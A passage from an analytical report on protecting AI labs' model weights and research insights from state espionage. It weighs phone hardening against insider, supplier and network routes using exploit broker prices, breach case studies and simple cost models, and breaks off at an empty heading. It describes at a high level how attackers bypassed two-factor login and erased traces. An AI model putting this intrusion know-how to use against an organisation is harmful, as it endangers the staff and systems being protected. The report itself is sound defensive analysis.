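If a state can use its tool a thousand times before anyone finds it, hardening adds almost nothing to the cost of an attack. If it loses the tool after about ten uses, hardening adds $700,000 per target, or 7 percent of an OC4 budget. The added cost therefore depends on how soon the tool is detected. A lab that checks its staff's phones for spyware raises the chance of detection, q, which also makes phones in Lockdown Mode more expensive to attack.

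Phone attacks are sometimes discovered. In September 2026 Apple fixed a zero-day that Meta's security team had reported, and warned that it had been used in an "extremely sophisticated attack" (Kovacs, 2026, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*). The attacker can no longer use that flaw against an updated iPhone.

An exploit keeps some of its value after the flaw it uses is patched. The Coruna kit relied partly on a browser flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits Across Five Chains* (2026) reports that attackers were still using it in 2025 against phones whose owners had not updated. When a flaw is patched, a state therefore first loses access to targets that update promptly, which would include an AI lab whose staff do so.

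Losing control of a tool can also hurt the state that built it. Rocky Cole, a former US National Security Agency employee who co-founded the security firm iVerify, thinks Coruna was very likely built for or sold to a US customer before it escaped. He bases this on the code's style and its resemblance to earlier tools, so the origin remains unproven. He compares Coruna to EternalBlue, a Windows exploit attributed to the agency. Others stole EternalBlue and used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks (Jacobs, *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data*). A state that expects its exploits to end up with its enemies has a reason to save them for its most important targets, and R in the formula should include the damage from such leaks.

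Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, makes a similar calculation from the buyer's side. He values a flaw at the payoff a particular buyer expects from it, minus the value it loses over time and the costs of finding it, combining it with others, maintaining it and being exposed. He also thinks AI is speeding up both the discovery of flaws and their loss of value.

### AI made flaws cheaper to find in 2026

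Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, tested seven generally available AI models on a critical zero-day in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but that finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September, when one model took 13 minutes. Eight months before the September test, the best model had failed to find it after 25 hours and $350.

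This is one flaw found in one test, run by a company with a product to sell. A phone attack also needs several flaws that work together, and code that exploits each of them reliably. Finding a browser flaw for $4 is still far from building a product that Crowdfense would buy for $7 million.

Writing exploits also seems to be getting faster. Calif, the team that later appeared to hack an iPhone in Lockdown Mode, said in May that it had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to build a working exploit for the core of Apple's Mac operating system in five days, according to *Apple a plafonné le nombre de rapports de bogues*. Bynario, a security firm with seven staff, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 Mac flaws in three weeks, after reporting eight in all of 2025. Sims writes in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that one of the resulting exploits would sell for up to $200,000 on the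 black market. Apple's newest protection against memory attacks could not catch it because it didn't corrupt the computer's memory. iPhones are harder to break into than Macs, but the two share a good deal of software.

Criminals have also begun to benefit from AI. In May Google linked a zero-day to a criminal group that had probably written the exploit with AI help. The exploit let attackers who already had a valid password bypass two-factor login in a popular administration tool. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google and the tool's maker disclosed the flaw before the group could use it on a large scale. Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the exploit's textbook formatting and made-up severity score.

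Defenders use the same systems. Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 flaws, and Apple credited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with finding some of them. Apple also released some fixes planned for iOS 26.6 in an earlier update. Sims notes that the last two versions of Chrome fixed more than 1,000 flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined, and that Google now releases updates more often.

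AI has also created a new bottleneck for defenders, because people still have to check most reports. Apple now limits how many open reports each researcher may have and makes anyone who reaches the limit wait 30 days, which held up Bynario's findings. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, fewer than 5 percent of bounty reports in 2025 described real flaws, down from more than 15 percent before AI-written reports became common.

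AI lowers R, because a replacement chain is cheaper, and raises q, because someone else is more likely to find and fix the same flaw. If the price of a replacement falls from $7 million to $3.5 million while the chance of losing the tool per use rises from 1 to 2 percent, one more attack still costs $90,000. Nobody has published figures good enough to tell which effect is larger. Crowdfense's early 2026 list isn't enough either, because it predates most of these results.

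A large number of fixes helps staff who update the same day, but attackers can also learn from the fixes which flaws to try on staff who wait. A lab can influence which effect matters more on its own phones by getting staff to update quickly.

### The tools for other routes cost less

The same price list that lists an iPhone exploit chain at $7 million has much lower prices for exploits against the equipment at the edge of a company's network.

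| What the exploit attacks | Crowdfense's top offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click | $7,000,000 |
| Android phone, zero-click | $5,000,000 |
| VMware software that separates virtual machines | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall or router | $100,000 |
| Windows, to gain full control from a limited account | $100,000 |
| Home or small-office router | $50,000 |

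A state could buy 70 firewall exploits for the price of the iPhone chain. TrendAI argues that this is why states favour such devices, which it calls "affordable enough to burn". A firewall exploit only gets a spy to the edge of the network, but a state could add one exploit for Windows and one for VMware for $700,000 in total, a tenth of the price of the iPhone chain.

TrendAI sells network security, so it has an interest in making this threat look serious. But the prices come from the brokers themselves, and Zerodium's older list has the same pattern. The comparison also leaves out what happens after the break-in. A spy inside the network still has to get past the lab's monitoring to find anything valuable, whereas a spy with access to a researcher's phone can start listening immediately.

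Bribes can be cheaper still. Saudi Arabia paid Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter employee who looked up dissidents' accounts, about $242,000, including the value of a watch. That is 3.5 percent of the price of the iPhone exploit chain, though it excludes the salaries of the officers who recruited him. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, but someone has to plug it in.

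Hardening a phone therefore probably pushes a state towards cheaper methods. If those methods are still a worse choice for the state, it must be because they take longer or cause more trouble when discovered.

### Insiders

Linwei Ding is the best-documented insider at a company that develops leading AI models. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided Google's controls by copying the contents of files into a notes app on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those.

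Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number of files he took at more than 500, while a later indictment puts it at more than 1,000. The jury found that he had stolen over 2,000 pages. The pages covered the designs of Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). He took no model weights. Much of the material was too long and detailed to pass on in conversation, so a spy listening through a colleague's phone would have learned little of it.

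Meanwhile, a startup in China discussed making Ding its chief technology officer in 2022, and he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in 2023. While he was in China promoting it, an intern scanned his badge so that he appeared to be at work in Google's office. A badge that anyone can scan is a weakness in an employer's own procedures, and participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated such weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker to exploit.

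According to the indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded more files, questioned him and accepted his written assurance that he had deleted them. Google did not search his account history until later that month, when it learned from outside the company that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The search found uploads from the previous year. Google's logs had contained the evidence for about 19 months.

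A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

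The case is only indirect evidence about states, since the judge found no proof that Ding was knowingly working for one. It does show how long an insider can keep copying files at a company with a large security team. Ding faces prison, while any government that benefited has lost only the companies' access to American business. A state may even prefer an employee who acts on his own initiative, because that puts none of its officers at risk.

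In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files in late July before leaving for OpenAI. xAI says it found the copying in its security logs within weeks. Both companies are American and the case has no apparent connection to a state, but it suggests that a lab that routinely reviews its logs can catch this kind of insider quickly.

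### Suppliers

SolarWinds is a US company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and hid a back door in its updates. About 18,000 customers installed an infected update in 2020. The hackers then chose which of them to spy on, and the White House later said they had entered nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They took emails, documents and the tools that the security firm FireEye used to test its clients' defences.

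A phone did help to expose the hackers, but it was their own and not one they had hacked. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, told CBS that his staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account for approving logins. When they called the employee, he said the phone wasn't his. The hackers had stolen his password and registered the phone themselves. FireEye traced the intrusion back to Orion and went public in December 2020, about 15 months after the hackers first got into SolarWinds. The US Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May but did not recognise what it had found.

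In April 2021 the United States blamed the Russian service, expelled ten diplomats and imposed sanctions. Russia denied involvement, and nobody went to prison. The service had read American officials' emails for months, and that access was probably worth the penalties.

The operation against XZ Utils, a free data-compression program included in most versions of Linux, took even more patience. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing improvements in 2021, won the trust of the overworked volunteer who ran the project and gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a back door that would have let its owner into a vast number of servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door five weeks later while investigating why his logins were taking half a second longer than usual. The main Linux distributions had not yet put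 that version into their stable releases, so the attackers apparently stole nothing.

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, but the patience and skill suggest a state. When the attempt failed, the attackers lost more than two years of work, but they lost no officer and suffered no sanctions. Freund's discovery also depended on luck, since a slightly more efficient back door would not have slowed his logins.

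Attackers have since reached AI companies through their suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had exported data about its business customers, including names and email addresses, from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. Mixpanel traced the breach to fraudulent text messages sent to its staff, and said it had detected the messages earlier that month. The intruder got no conversations or passwords, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect to many companies' AI models, designed to steal passwords and access keys. Developers spotted them within hours, but Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, said the attack had affected it.

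Neither incident is known to involve a state stealing weights or insights. They suggest that crude supplier attacks come to light quickly, partly because many organisations receive the same bad software and any of them can raise the alarm. Wide distribution helps less when the hackers use the back door on only a few victims. Thousands of SolarWinds customers had the back door, but most had no reason to notice it because the hackers left them alone.

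### Company networks

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed them. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It isn't publicly known how long the hacker had access, and the hacker faced no known consequences.

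This case matters most to a lab considering phone hardening, because a network break-in yielded the kind of secret that supporters of hardening hope to protect. Employees had typed algorithmic insights into a forum where one intruder could read many conversations at once, including old ones, whereas a phone's microphone picks up only what people say after the hack.

AI staff also receive targeted fraudulent emails. In May 2024 the email security firm Proofpoint described a campaign that sent malware to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to a single leading US AI organisation. The sender claimed to need help with an AI tool. Proofpoint thought a Chinese-speaking group was probably responsible. OpenAI later said that a suspected China-based group had sent similar messages to its employees' personal and work addresses, and that its security systems had blocked them. No one has reported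 that the attackers took anything, and they lost only the email accounts and servers that the defenders identified.

Attackers can also reach a company's data by breaking into the service that stores it. In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems accept as proof of identity, to open the email accounts of about 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The intrusion began in mid-May. Microsoft missed it, and the State Department noticed it about a month later through an alert its own staff had written. An investigation by the US Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. China denied responsibility, and the hackers faced no publicly known punishment.

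A lab that keeps its email and documents with a cloud company depends on that company's secrets staying safe, as well as its own. A break-in at the cloud company bypasses every employee's phone and most of the lab's own defences.

The firewall and remote-access devices in Crowdfense's price list are a more common way in. TrendAI describes four campaigns in 18 months against Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets employees log in from outside and has around 33,000 installations worldwide. In one, a suspected Chinese group known as UNC5221 began exploiting a flaw in mid-March 2025, about a month after Ivanti had fixed it. The security firm Mandiant published a warning on 3 April. Attackers on such devices installed tools that delete log entries and change file timestamps. They also stole session data from logged-in employees, which could let them use internal applications without login codes. TrendAI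 doesn't say what they took from individual victims.

The apparent speed of that discovery is misleading. Using the certificate that the group's malware relied on to recognise its own, TrendAI found two compromised machines first seen in July 2024, six months before anyone disclosed the related Ivanti flaw. They may have been test machines or victims of an earlier zero-day.

In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published an analysis of files leaked from a spy's workstation and attributed them to a North Korean group. TrendAI and two other firms later concluded that the operator was more likely Chinese and had been imitating the North Koreans. The operator was mostly inactive on Chinese holidays but worked on North Korean ones, and some of the tools matched UNC5221's. A breach can expose a state's methods without showing which state was responsible, and that uncertainty limits the diplomatic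 consequences.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

The dated cases give the following intervals between the first known activity and the discovery.

| Case | Route | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Insider | About 19 months |
| SolarWinds | Supplier | About 15 months |
| XZ Utils | Supplier | Five weeks from release, more than two years from the first contribution |
| Microsoft's signing key | Network | About a month from the first known email access |
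| Ivanti, March 2025 | Network | About three weeks |

There are too few cases to rank the routes. In these cases, network attacks were discovered fastest, although some supporters of hardening expect insiders to be easier to detect. Recruiting someone creates a witness, but an employee using access he already has can appear to be doing his job.

Broader statistics on how long intruders go undetected vary widely depending on which intruders they count. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median was 11 days. That figure includes ransomware attacks, in which the criminals reveal themselves to demand payment. The median was five days when the criminals told the victim and 26 when another outsider, such as the police, did. In September 2025, Google reported an average of 393 days for UNC5221's campaign with a back door called Brickstorm, which hit US technology and law firms, among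 others.

A state that goes undetected in a network for 393 days has time to read most of what it came for. A lab should plan around the detection time for espionage, since an intelligence service that wants algorithmic insights has no reason to reveal itself by demanding a ransom.

The 393-day figure probably understates the problem, because only operations that have been discovered can be measured. RAND notes that most long-running state intrusions last for years before discovery. It also notes that most attacks by highly resourced states never become public, so an analysis of known cases will systematically underestimate how often such attacks happen and how feasible they are.

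The bias also distorts which methods look easy to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state runs 20 careless operations and 80 careful ones. If defenders find half of the careless operations and 5 percent of the careful ones, the public record contains ten careless operations and four careful ones. Someone who studies the record will conclude that most operations are careless, although four in five were careful.

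The same bias affects every route to a different degree. Insider cases become public when prosecutors bring them to court, but a company that quietly dismisses someone leaves no public record. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum stayed out of the news for more than a year because the company chose not to announce it. Supplier attacks are harder to hide because customers have copies of the tampered software. The record of phone attacks may be fairly complete for commercial spyware but very thin for the best state tools.

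The evidence therefore partly supports the claim that hardening phones drives states to methods that are easier to detect. The claim is plausible for tampering with widely used software and for recruiting a stranger, since someone has to approach that person and the approach can go wrong. It is weak when a state can use an employee who already has access or a $100,000 firewall exploit. States have also lost little when they were caught. The heaviest known penalty in these cases was the expulsion of ten diplomats and a set of sanctions, and in the payoff model, states that lose so little are the most likely to switch routes when phones become harder to hack.

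## Does a hacked phone make the other routes easier?

The earlier models treat the four routes as independent, so in them hacking a researcher's phone does not help a state bribe a colleague or break into the network. But phones contain messages, passwords and locations that could help with both. If they do, hardening phones makes several routes harder at once, and the sceptic's calculations understate its value.

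The gain from hardening is then

gain = (cut in the chance of a phone hack) × (risk of theft if the state has hacked the phone − risk of theft if it has not).

When researchers discuss a secret near their phones, hacking one phone can be enough to steal the secret. The risk of theft once a phone is hacked is then close to 100 percent, and the formula gives the same result as before. Model weights are not on any phone, so hardening phones protects the weights only if a hacked phone raises the chance of success on another route. A hacked phone could help a spy recruit an insider, log in to the network or work out whom to target.

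### What spyware collected at Kaspersky

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky found spyware on its own employees' iPhones and named the attack Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky (2023), in *A matter of triangulation*, reported that the spyware had infected several dozen phones belonging to middle and top managers.

Each phone received an invisible iMessage with a malicious attachment and processed it without any action by the owner. According to Kaspersky, the attackers used five flaws, four of them zero-days. Two of these flaws later appeared in the Coruna kit. One of those two let the attackers bypass a protection built into Apple's chips by using a hardware feature that Apple's own software doesn't use. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), who analysed the attack for Kaspersky, could not work out how the attackers had learned about the feature, and called the attack chain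 the most sophisticated they had ever seen. But the attachment was a watch-face file, and Lockdown Mode blocks most attachments other than images, so hardening might have stopped even this attack at the first step.

Kaspersky found the spyware in early 2023, when its monitoring system flagged unusual traffic from iPhones and iPads on its Moscow office Wi-Fi, according to Securelist, the company's research blog. One log entry Kaspersky published dates from September 2022, so the attackers had probably had access to at least one phone for months. Phones that used only the mobile network would not have shown up in that traffic. A lab that keeps personal phones off its Wi-Fi therefore loses one way to detect hacks on them.

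The table lists data that the attackers' tools could collect, according to Securelist, and how a spy could use each kind.

| Data | Possible use |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages | Finding someone to recruit |
| The keychain, where an iPhone stores passwords and other credentials | Logging in to company systems |
| Location, from GPS or the mobile network | Learning who goes where, and when |
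| App usage, and text recognised in photos | Learning about the owner's habits and work |
| Microphone recordings, three hours long by default | Overhearing secrets directly |

Kaspersky's investigators discussed the case in person, with their phones in airplane mode and sometimes in Faraday bags, so that the attackers would not learn of the investigation through the phones' microphones.

There is no public evidence that the attackers moved from the phones into Kaspersky's network, even though the phones were on the office Wi-Fi and the spyware could copy login details. The company said that "business processes and user data are not affected". Its researchers found code written for Macs in the attackers' tools but no sign of the spyware on any Mac.

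This is a security company's account of its own breach, and the attackers deleted traces. The attackers may also never have tried to go further. Kaspersky believed it was not the main target. Russia's Federal Security Service blamed the US National Security Agency and said the attack had also hit diplomatic staff in Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users*. Attackers who only wanted to follow what diplomats and managers were saying didn't need to enter a network. The case shows that a hacked phone contains material useful for other routes, but it doesn't show anyone using it that way.

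### Finding someone to recruit

An intelligence officer looking for an insider needs an employee who will agree to help and won't report the approach. Private messages can help the officer find one, since they may show that an employee is in debt, resents a missed promotion or is hiding an affair. A group chat can expose several colleagues at once, including those whose own phones are secure.

In the earlier payoff example, bribing an insider had a payoff of −25 for a state that loses 200 when someone detects it. If stolen messages help the officer choose a safer candidate and halve the 30 percent chance of detection, the payoff becomes

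0.40 × 100 − 5 − 0.15 × 200 = 5,

so the bribe is now worth trying. The state would not hack a phone for this alone, because in the same example a phone attack costs it 6 in effort and risk and succeeds only 30 percent of the time. But a state that is already reading a researcher's messages for another reason gets this help for free.

There is little public evidence that a hacked phone makes the other routes easier. No one has reported that a hacked phone played a part in the recruitment of Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter, and Linwei Ding may have taken Google's files on his own initiative. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought human intelligence was highly feasible even for amateurs, so an intelligence officer doesn't need spyware for it.

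Court cases are a poor source of evidence for the link, however. To convict an employee of selling information, prosecutors don't have to explain how a foreign service chose that employee, and they may not know.

Hardening phones probably makes it a little harder and riskier for a state to recruit lab staff. It can't do much more than that, because intelligence officers were finding people to bribe long before mobile phones existed.

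### Logging in to the network

Many companies ask staff to approve logins on their phones or type in a code the phone displays. A phone may also store passwords, as well as cookies, which are small files that keep its owner logged in to a service. Someone who copies the right cookie can sometimes use the account without entering a password or a code. According to Kaspersky's *TriangleDB*, phones "can serve as access keys to work-related services", and the keychain that the Triangulation spyware copied may contain certificates and digital identities as well as passwords.

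The LastPass breach of 2022 shows how attackers can use such material, although they took it from computers. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined the company about £1.2 million, and its *Penalty Notice* (2025) is the fullest official account of the breach.

The attackers first got into a software developer's work laptop, and LastPass never established how. They waited for the developer to log in and pass the second security check, then used that access to copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories. These contained an encrypted key to the backups of LastPass's customer database. Only four senior engineers could decrypt it, with keys they kept in their LastPass work accounts.

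The day after an alert exposed that intrusion, an attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers. A program recorded the master password as the engineer typed it. A stolen cookie made the attacker's computer look like a trusted device, which bypassed the second login check. The engineer had linked a private LastPass account to the work one, as was common at the company, so the same password opened both.

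LastPass then replaced some of the keys that protected the backups. This didn't help, because the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's account two days after LastPass finished. The attacker downloaded the backups over the following weeks, including data about 1.6 million UK customers. Customers' stored passwords remained encrypted, according to the ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025).

A hacked phone could have given the attackers most of what they took from the engineer's computer. People type master passwords into their phones too, and phones store cookies for trusted devices. The regulator faulted LastPass for letting senior staff open work accounts on personal devices and use one password for work and private accounts. Both criticisms also apply to phones. LastPass banned linked accounts in 2023 and had given every employee a company-owned mobile device by the end of 2024.

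On the engineer's computer, one known flaw in an outdated copy of the media program Plex was enough to install the recording program. Phones keep apps apart from one another, so on a phone an attacker usually needs several flaws to get from one app to everything else, as happened at Kaspersky. The breach is also weak evidence about state attackers, because the regulator did not identify who was responsible and could not tell whether a single group was behind both intrusions.

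Hardware security keys weaken this link more than phone hardening does. The employee has to touch the key, and it responds only to the genuine website, so a spy with a password and a code from the phone still can't log in. This works only if the lab refuses to accept phone codes as a backup. A hardware key doesn't stop someone from copying a session cookie after the employee has logged in. The lab can limit that by ending sessions quickly and by allowing access to sensitive systems only from its own laptops, so that a researcher's personal phone has no useful session to steal.

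States can also get around phone approval without hacking the phone. Lockdown Mode would not have stopped the SolarWinds hackers, who registered their own phone to a FireEye employee's account.

### Choosing whom to target, and when

The LastPass attackers apparently learned that only four engineers had access to the decryption key before targeting one of them, according to the technology news site The Stack. Internal documents they had already copied from a developer's laptop may have helped.

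An AI lab that follows RAND's advice for SL3 allows about 20 people to make copies of its weights. Suppose the lab has 1,000 employees and a state doesn't know who those 20 are. If it hacks phones at random, it will need about 48 on average to reach one of them. If each attack has a 1 percent chance of exposing the state's tool, the chance of exposing it over 48 attacks is about 38 percent. A state that knows the 20 names needs to hack only one phone, so a short access list protects the weights but also makes the names on it more valuable to a spy.

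One hacked phone can reveal many of those names. Its contacts and messages may show who belongs to a project group and whom people call when a system fails. Calendars and location history show when someone is travelling with a laptop or away from home. Citizen Lab's *Something to Remember Us By* describes spyware on a phone that Russian authorities had returned to its owner. The spyware was hidden in an altered copy of a real app and requested permission to read contacts, calendar entries and precise location.

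An older case suggests that spies don't always start with the phone. The hacking group Pawn Storm attacked many minor targets in the hope of getting close to important ones, according to *Pawn Storm in iOS Apps and Other Cases of Mobile Links*, by the security company Trend Micro. Trend Micro counted the group's iPhone spyware among the advanced tools it might use late in an operation, after infecting an important target.

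A state can do without this link more easily than the other two. AI researchers put their names on papers, and many list their projects on public profiles. The call records that Salt Typhoon took from phone companies show who talks to whom. Data brokers sell location histories collected by ordinary apps, and Lockdown Mode doesn't stop an app from using a location the owner has agreed to share. The LastPass attackers also used data from a separate breach, according to NetSec.news' *LastPass Says DevOps Engineer's Home Computer was Hacked*. Hardening phones keeps the most private details from a spy, but the spy can still get a rough list of who works on what from other sources.

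### Phones linked to AI companies

In June 2025 the phone security company iVerify said it had found signs of attacks on iPhones in the United States and the European Union. It said the phones' owners included people at AI companies, political campaigns, media organisations and governments (iVerify, 2025). Its technical report, *What's in a (Nick)name*, refers more broadly to technology companies.

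The report analysed crash data from nearly 50,000 devices between April 2024 and January 2025. A few phones had crashed while iMessage was processing an update to a contact's name or photo. iVerify traced the crashes to a flaw it called NICKNAME, which an attacker might be able to exploit with only the owner's phone number or Apple ID. The crashes made up less than 0.001 percent of the crash logs and appeared only on phones of people spies might want to target. A senior EU official received a spyware warning from Apple about 30 days after one of the crashes. On another phone, something altered and emptied message folders 20 seconds after a crash, much as known spyware does when it removes its traces. Arghire reported that six phones were involved and that Chinese state hackers had targeted all the owners before. iVerify had "moderate confidence" in its conclusion and said it had no "smoking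 gun".

Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, told Axios (2025) that the company had thoroughly analysed iVerify's information and "strongly disagree[d] with the claims of a targeted attack against our users". Apple attributes the crashes to "a conventional software bug" that it has since fixed, as quoted in Bastille's *Possible Spyware Attack on High-Profile iPhone Users Underscores Growing Mobile Device Risk* (2025). The technical details are consistent with this, because the flaw appears when two parts of the phone's software use the same data at the same moment, which can crash a program without any attacker. iVerify accepts that the emptied folders could have an innocent explanation. The warning to the EU official may have concerned a different attack, and Apple, unlike iVerify, knows why it sent that warning.

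Both companies have something to sell. So does NowSecure, another phone security firm, one of whose experts found iVerify's analysis credible.

iVerify's best evidence is that the crashes happened only to likely targets, but its strength depends on who uses iVerify's product. If half of the phones belonged to likely targets, six random crashes would all fall on such phones only 1.6 percent of the time. If nine in ten did, it would happen 53 percent of the time. iVerify says that its data covers the general population as well as people at high risk, which helps its case. It also found the crash hard to reproduce in ordinary use, which counts against a simple accident.

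NICKNAME is therefore a disputed claim about people connected with AI companies, not a confirmed hack of an AI lab employee's phone. The incidents at OpenAI, Google and xAI described earlier don't include a confirmed hack of an employee's phone either. Even if iVerify is right, its findings don't show what the attackers took or whether they used it against an employer.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance. Kaspersky, whose business is finding malware, needed months to recover the spyware from phones in its own office, and most AI labs have less experience with this. A lab that did find a hacked phone might also keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about the intrusion into its forum.

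### How much the links add

These cases give no figure for how much a hacked phone improves a state's chances on the other routes, but an example with invented numbers shows how much that figure would matter. Suppose a state wants a lab's weights. Without a hacked phone, it has a 20 percent chance of stealing them through an insider, 20 percent through the network and 10 percent through a supplier, for an overall risk of 42.4 percent. A hacked phone raises the chance to 30 percent through an insider and 40 percent through the network, in both cases partly through better targeting. Hardening cuts the chance of a phone hack from 30 percent to 10 percent.

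| Routes that a hacked phone helps with | Risk of theft with a hacked phone | Gain from hardening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 0 points |
| Insider only | 49.6% | 1.4 points |
| Network only | 56.8% | 2.9 points |
| Insider and network | 62.2% | 4.0 points |

The gain in the last row supports the case for hardening, since it would be zero under the independent model. But it is much smaller than the 11.5 points that the same hardening would gain for a secret a spy could overhear through the phone.

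Suppose the lab also introduces hardware keys and strict session rules, so that a hacked phone no longer makes it easier to get into the network, and nothing else changes. The lab moves from the last row to the second, and hardening then lowers the risk by 1.4 points instead of 4.0. The keys and rules alone lower it by 3.8 points, almost as much as hardening alone. Together the two measures lower it by 5.2 points rather than 7.8, because they partly protect against the same thing.

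The keys and session rules probably do better than this in practice, since they also stop attackers who got a password from somewhere other than a phone. But hardening phones also makes it harder for a spy to read messages that could reveal whom to bribe.

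## Where phone protection ranks among a lab's security measures

A lab has limited security staff, and its researchers will put up with only so many rules. Before hardening phones, it should consider what else the same effort could achieve. RAND's two scales are a good place to start because they list what experts think a lab needs against each class of attacker.

### The order of measures for weights and insights

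The table lists RAND's main measures for protecting weights beside the phone measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for protecting insights. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions for weights | Phone measures for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multifactor login; updates within two weeks | None specific to phones |
| 2 | Weights only on servers; hardware security keys | Central management of every phone that can open systems holding insights |
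| 3 | Fewer people with access; interfaces that make copying hard; an insider-threat programme | No personal devices for research; work email only in a locked-down app, or not on phones at all |
| 4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output | Hardened modes such as Lockdown Mode; phones left outside secure research areas; no insights in messaging apps |
| 5 | Weights on a completely isolated network or in special hardware that can't output them | No discussion of insights outside approved areas |

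Central management is the earliest phone measure and may be the most useful. It lets a lab require encryption, screen locks and current software on every phone that opens its research systems, and wipe lost phones. Enforcing updates this way would have blocked the Coruna exploit kit.

None of RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights includes a hardened phone mode. Instead, SL3 bars personal phones from the lab's network unless they meet security rules like those for work devices, and SL4 prohibits staff from bringing phones into or near the place where the lab stores its weights.

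RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would still keep the weights safe after every other layer failed. Phone hardening can't meet that test, because a thief who had beaten all the other defences would take the weights from the servers without touching a phone.

Lockdown Mode still fits the thinking behind the higher levels. SL3 focuses mainly on shrinking the attack surface, which means everything an attacker can reach and try to break. RAND quotes security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". At SL4, RAND wants every device with sensitive access to expose far less than an ordinary computer does, and gives the Chromebook, a laptop built around a web browser, as an example. Lockdown Mode similarly reduces a phone's attack surface by switching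 features off. RAND presumably leaves it out because a lab at SL4 has little reason to give a phone sensitive access.

### What the placement implies

Hardened modes first appear at ISL4, where they are one of 39 additions. A lab that adopts the levels in order will by then have 59 other measures in place to protect insights, in addition to those for weights.

Each benchmark lists the estimated minimum measures for stopping one class of attacker. The placement of phone hardening suggests that a lab can probably stop criminals and dishonest employees without it, but needs it against standard state operations. The placement doesn't show that hardening is the sixtieth most valuable measure, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave priorities within a level to each lab's security team. In the earlier study, RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about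 which ones mattered most.

A measure placed late on the scale may still be useful against weaker attackers, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues weighed cost as well as protection when they set the levels. Lockdown Mode is among the cheapest of the 39 additions, so cost is unlikely to explain its late place. It more likely comes late because it protects mainly against zero-days, which few attackers below OC4 could afford.

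That was a reasonable view when the experts met in May 2025. Ten months later Google reported that criminals were using Coruna, which a surveillance company's customer had used earlier. The case for waiting until ISL4 is now somewhat weaker, at least for phones that miss updates.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend hardened modes only on mobile devices that staff use for insight-related work. Since ISL3 already bars personal devices from that work, the rule in practice covers only lab-owned phones. It doesn't cover a researcher's own phone, even though that is the phone most likely to be on the table when two colleagues talk over dinner.

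The lab has to protect that conversation by restricting where people talk. At ISL2 and ISL3 the lab relies mostly on training. At ISL4 staff may discuss extremely sensitive insights only in soundproofed rooms, and at ISL5 they may not discuss any protected insight outside approved areas. Until a lab adopts those rules, asking researchers to harden their personal phones goes beyond what the benchmark requires and covers a gap in it.

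### What the alternatives cost

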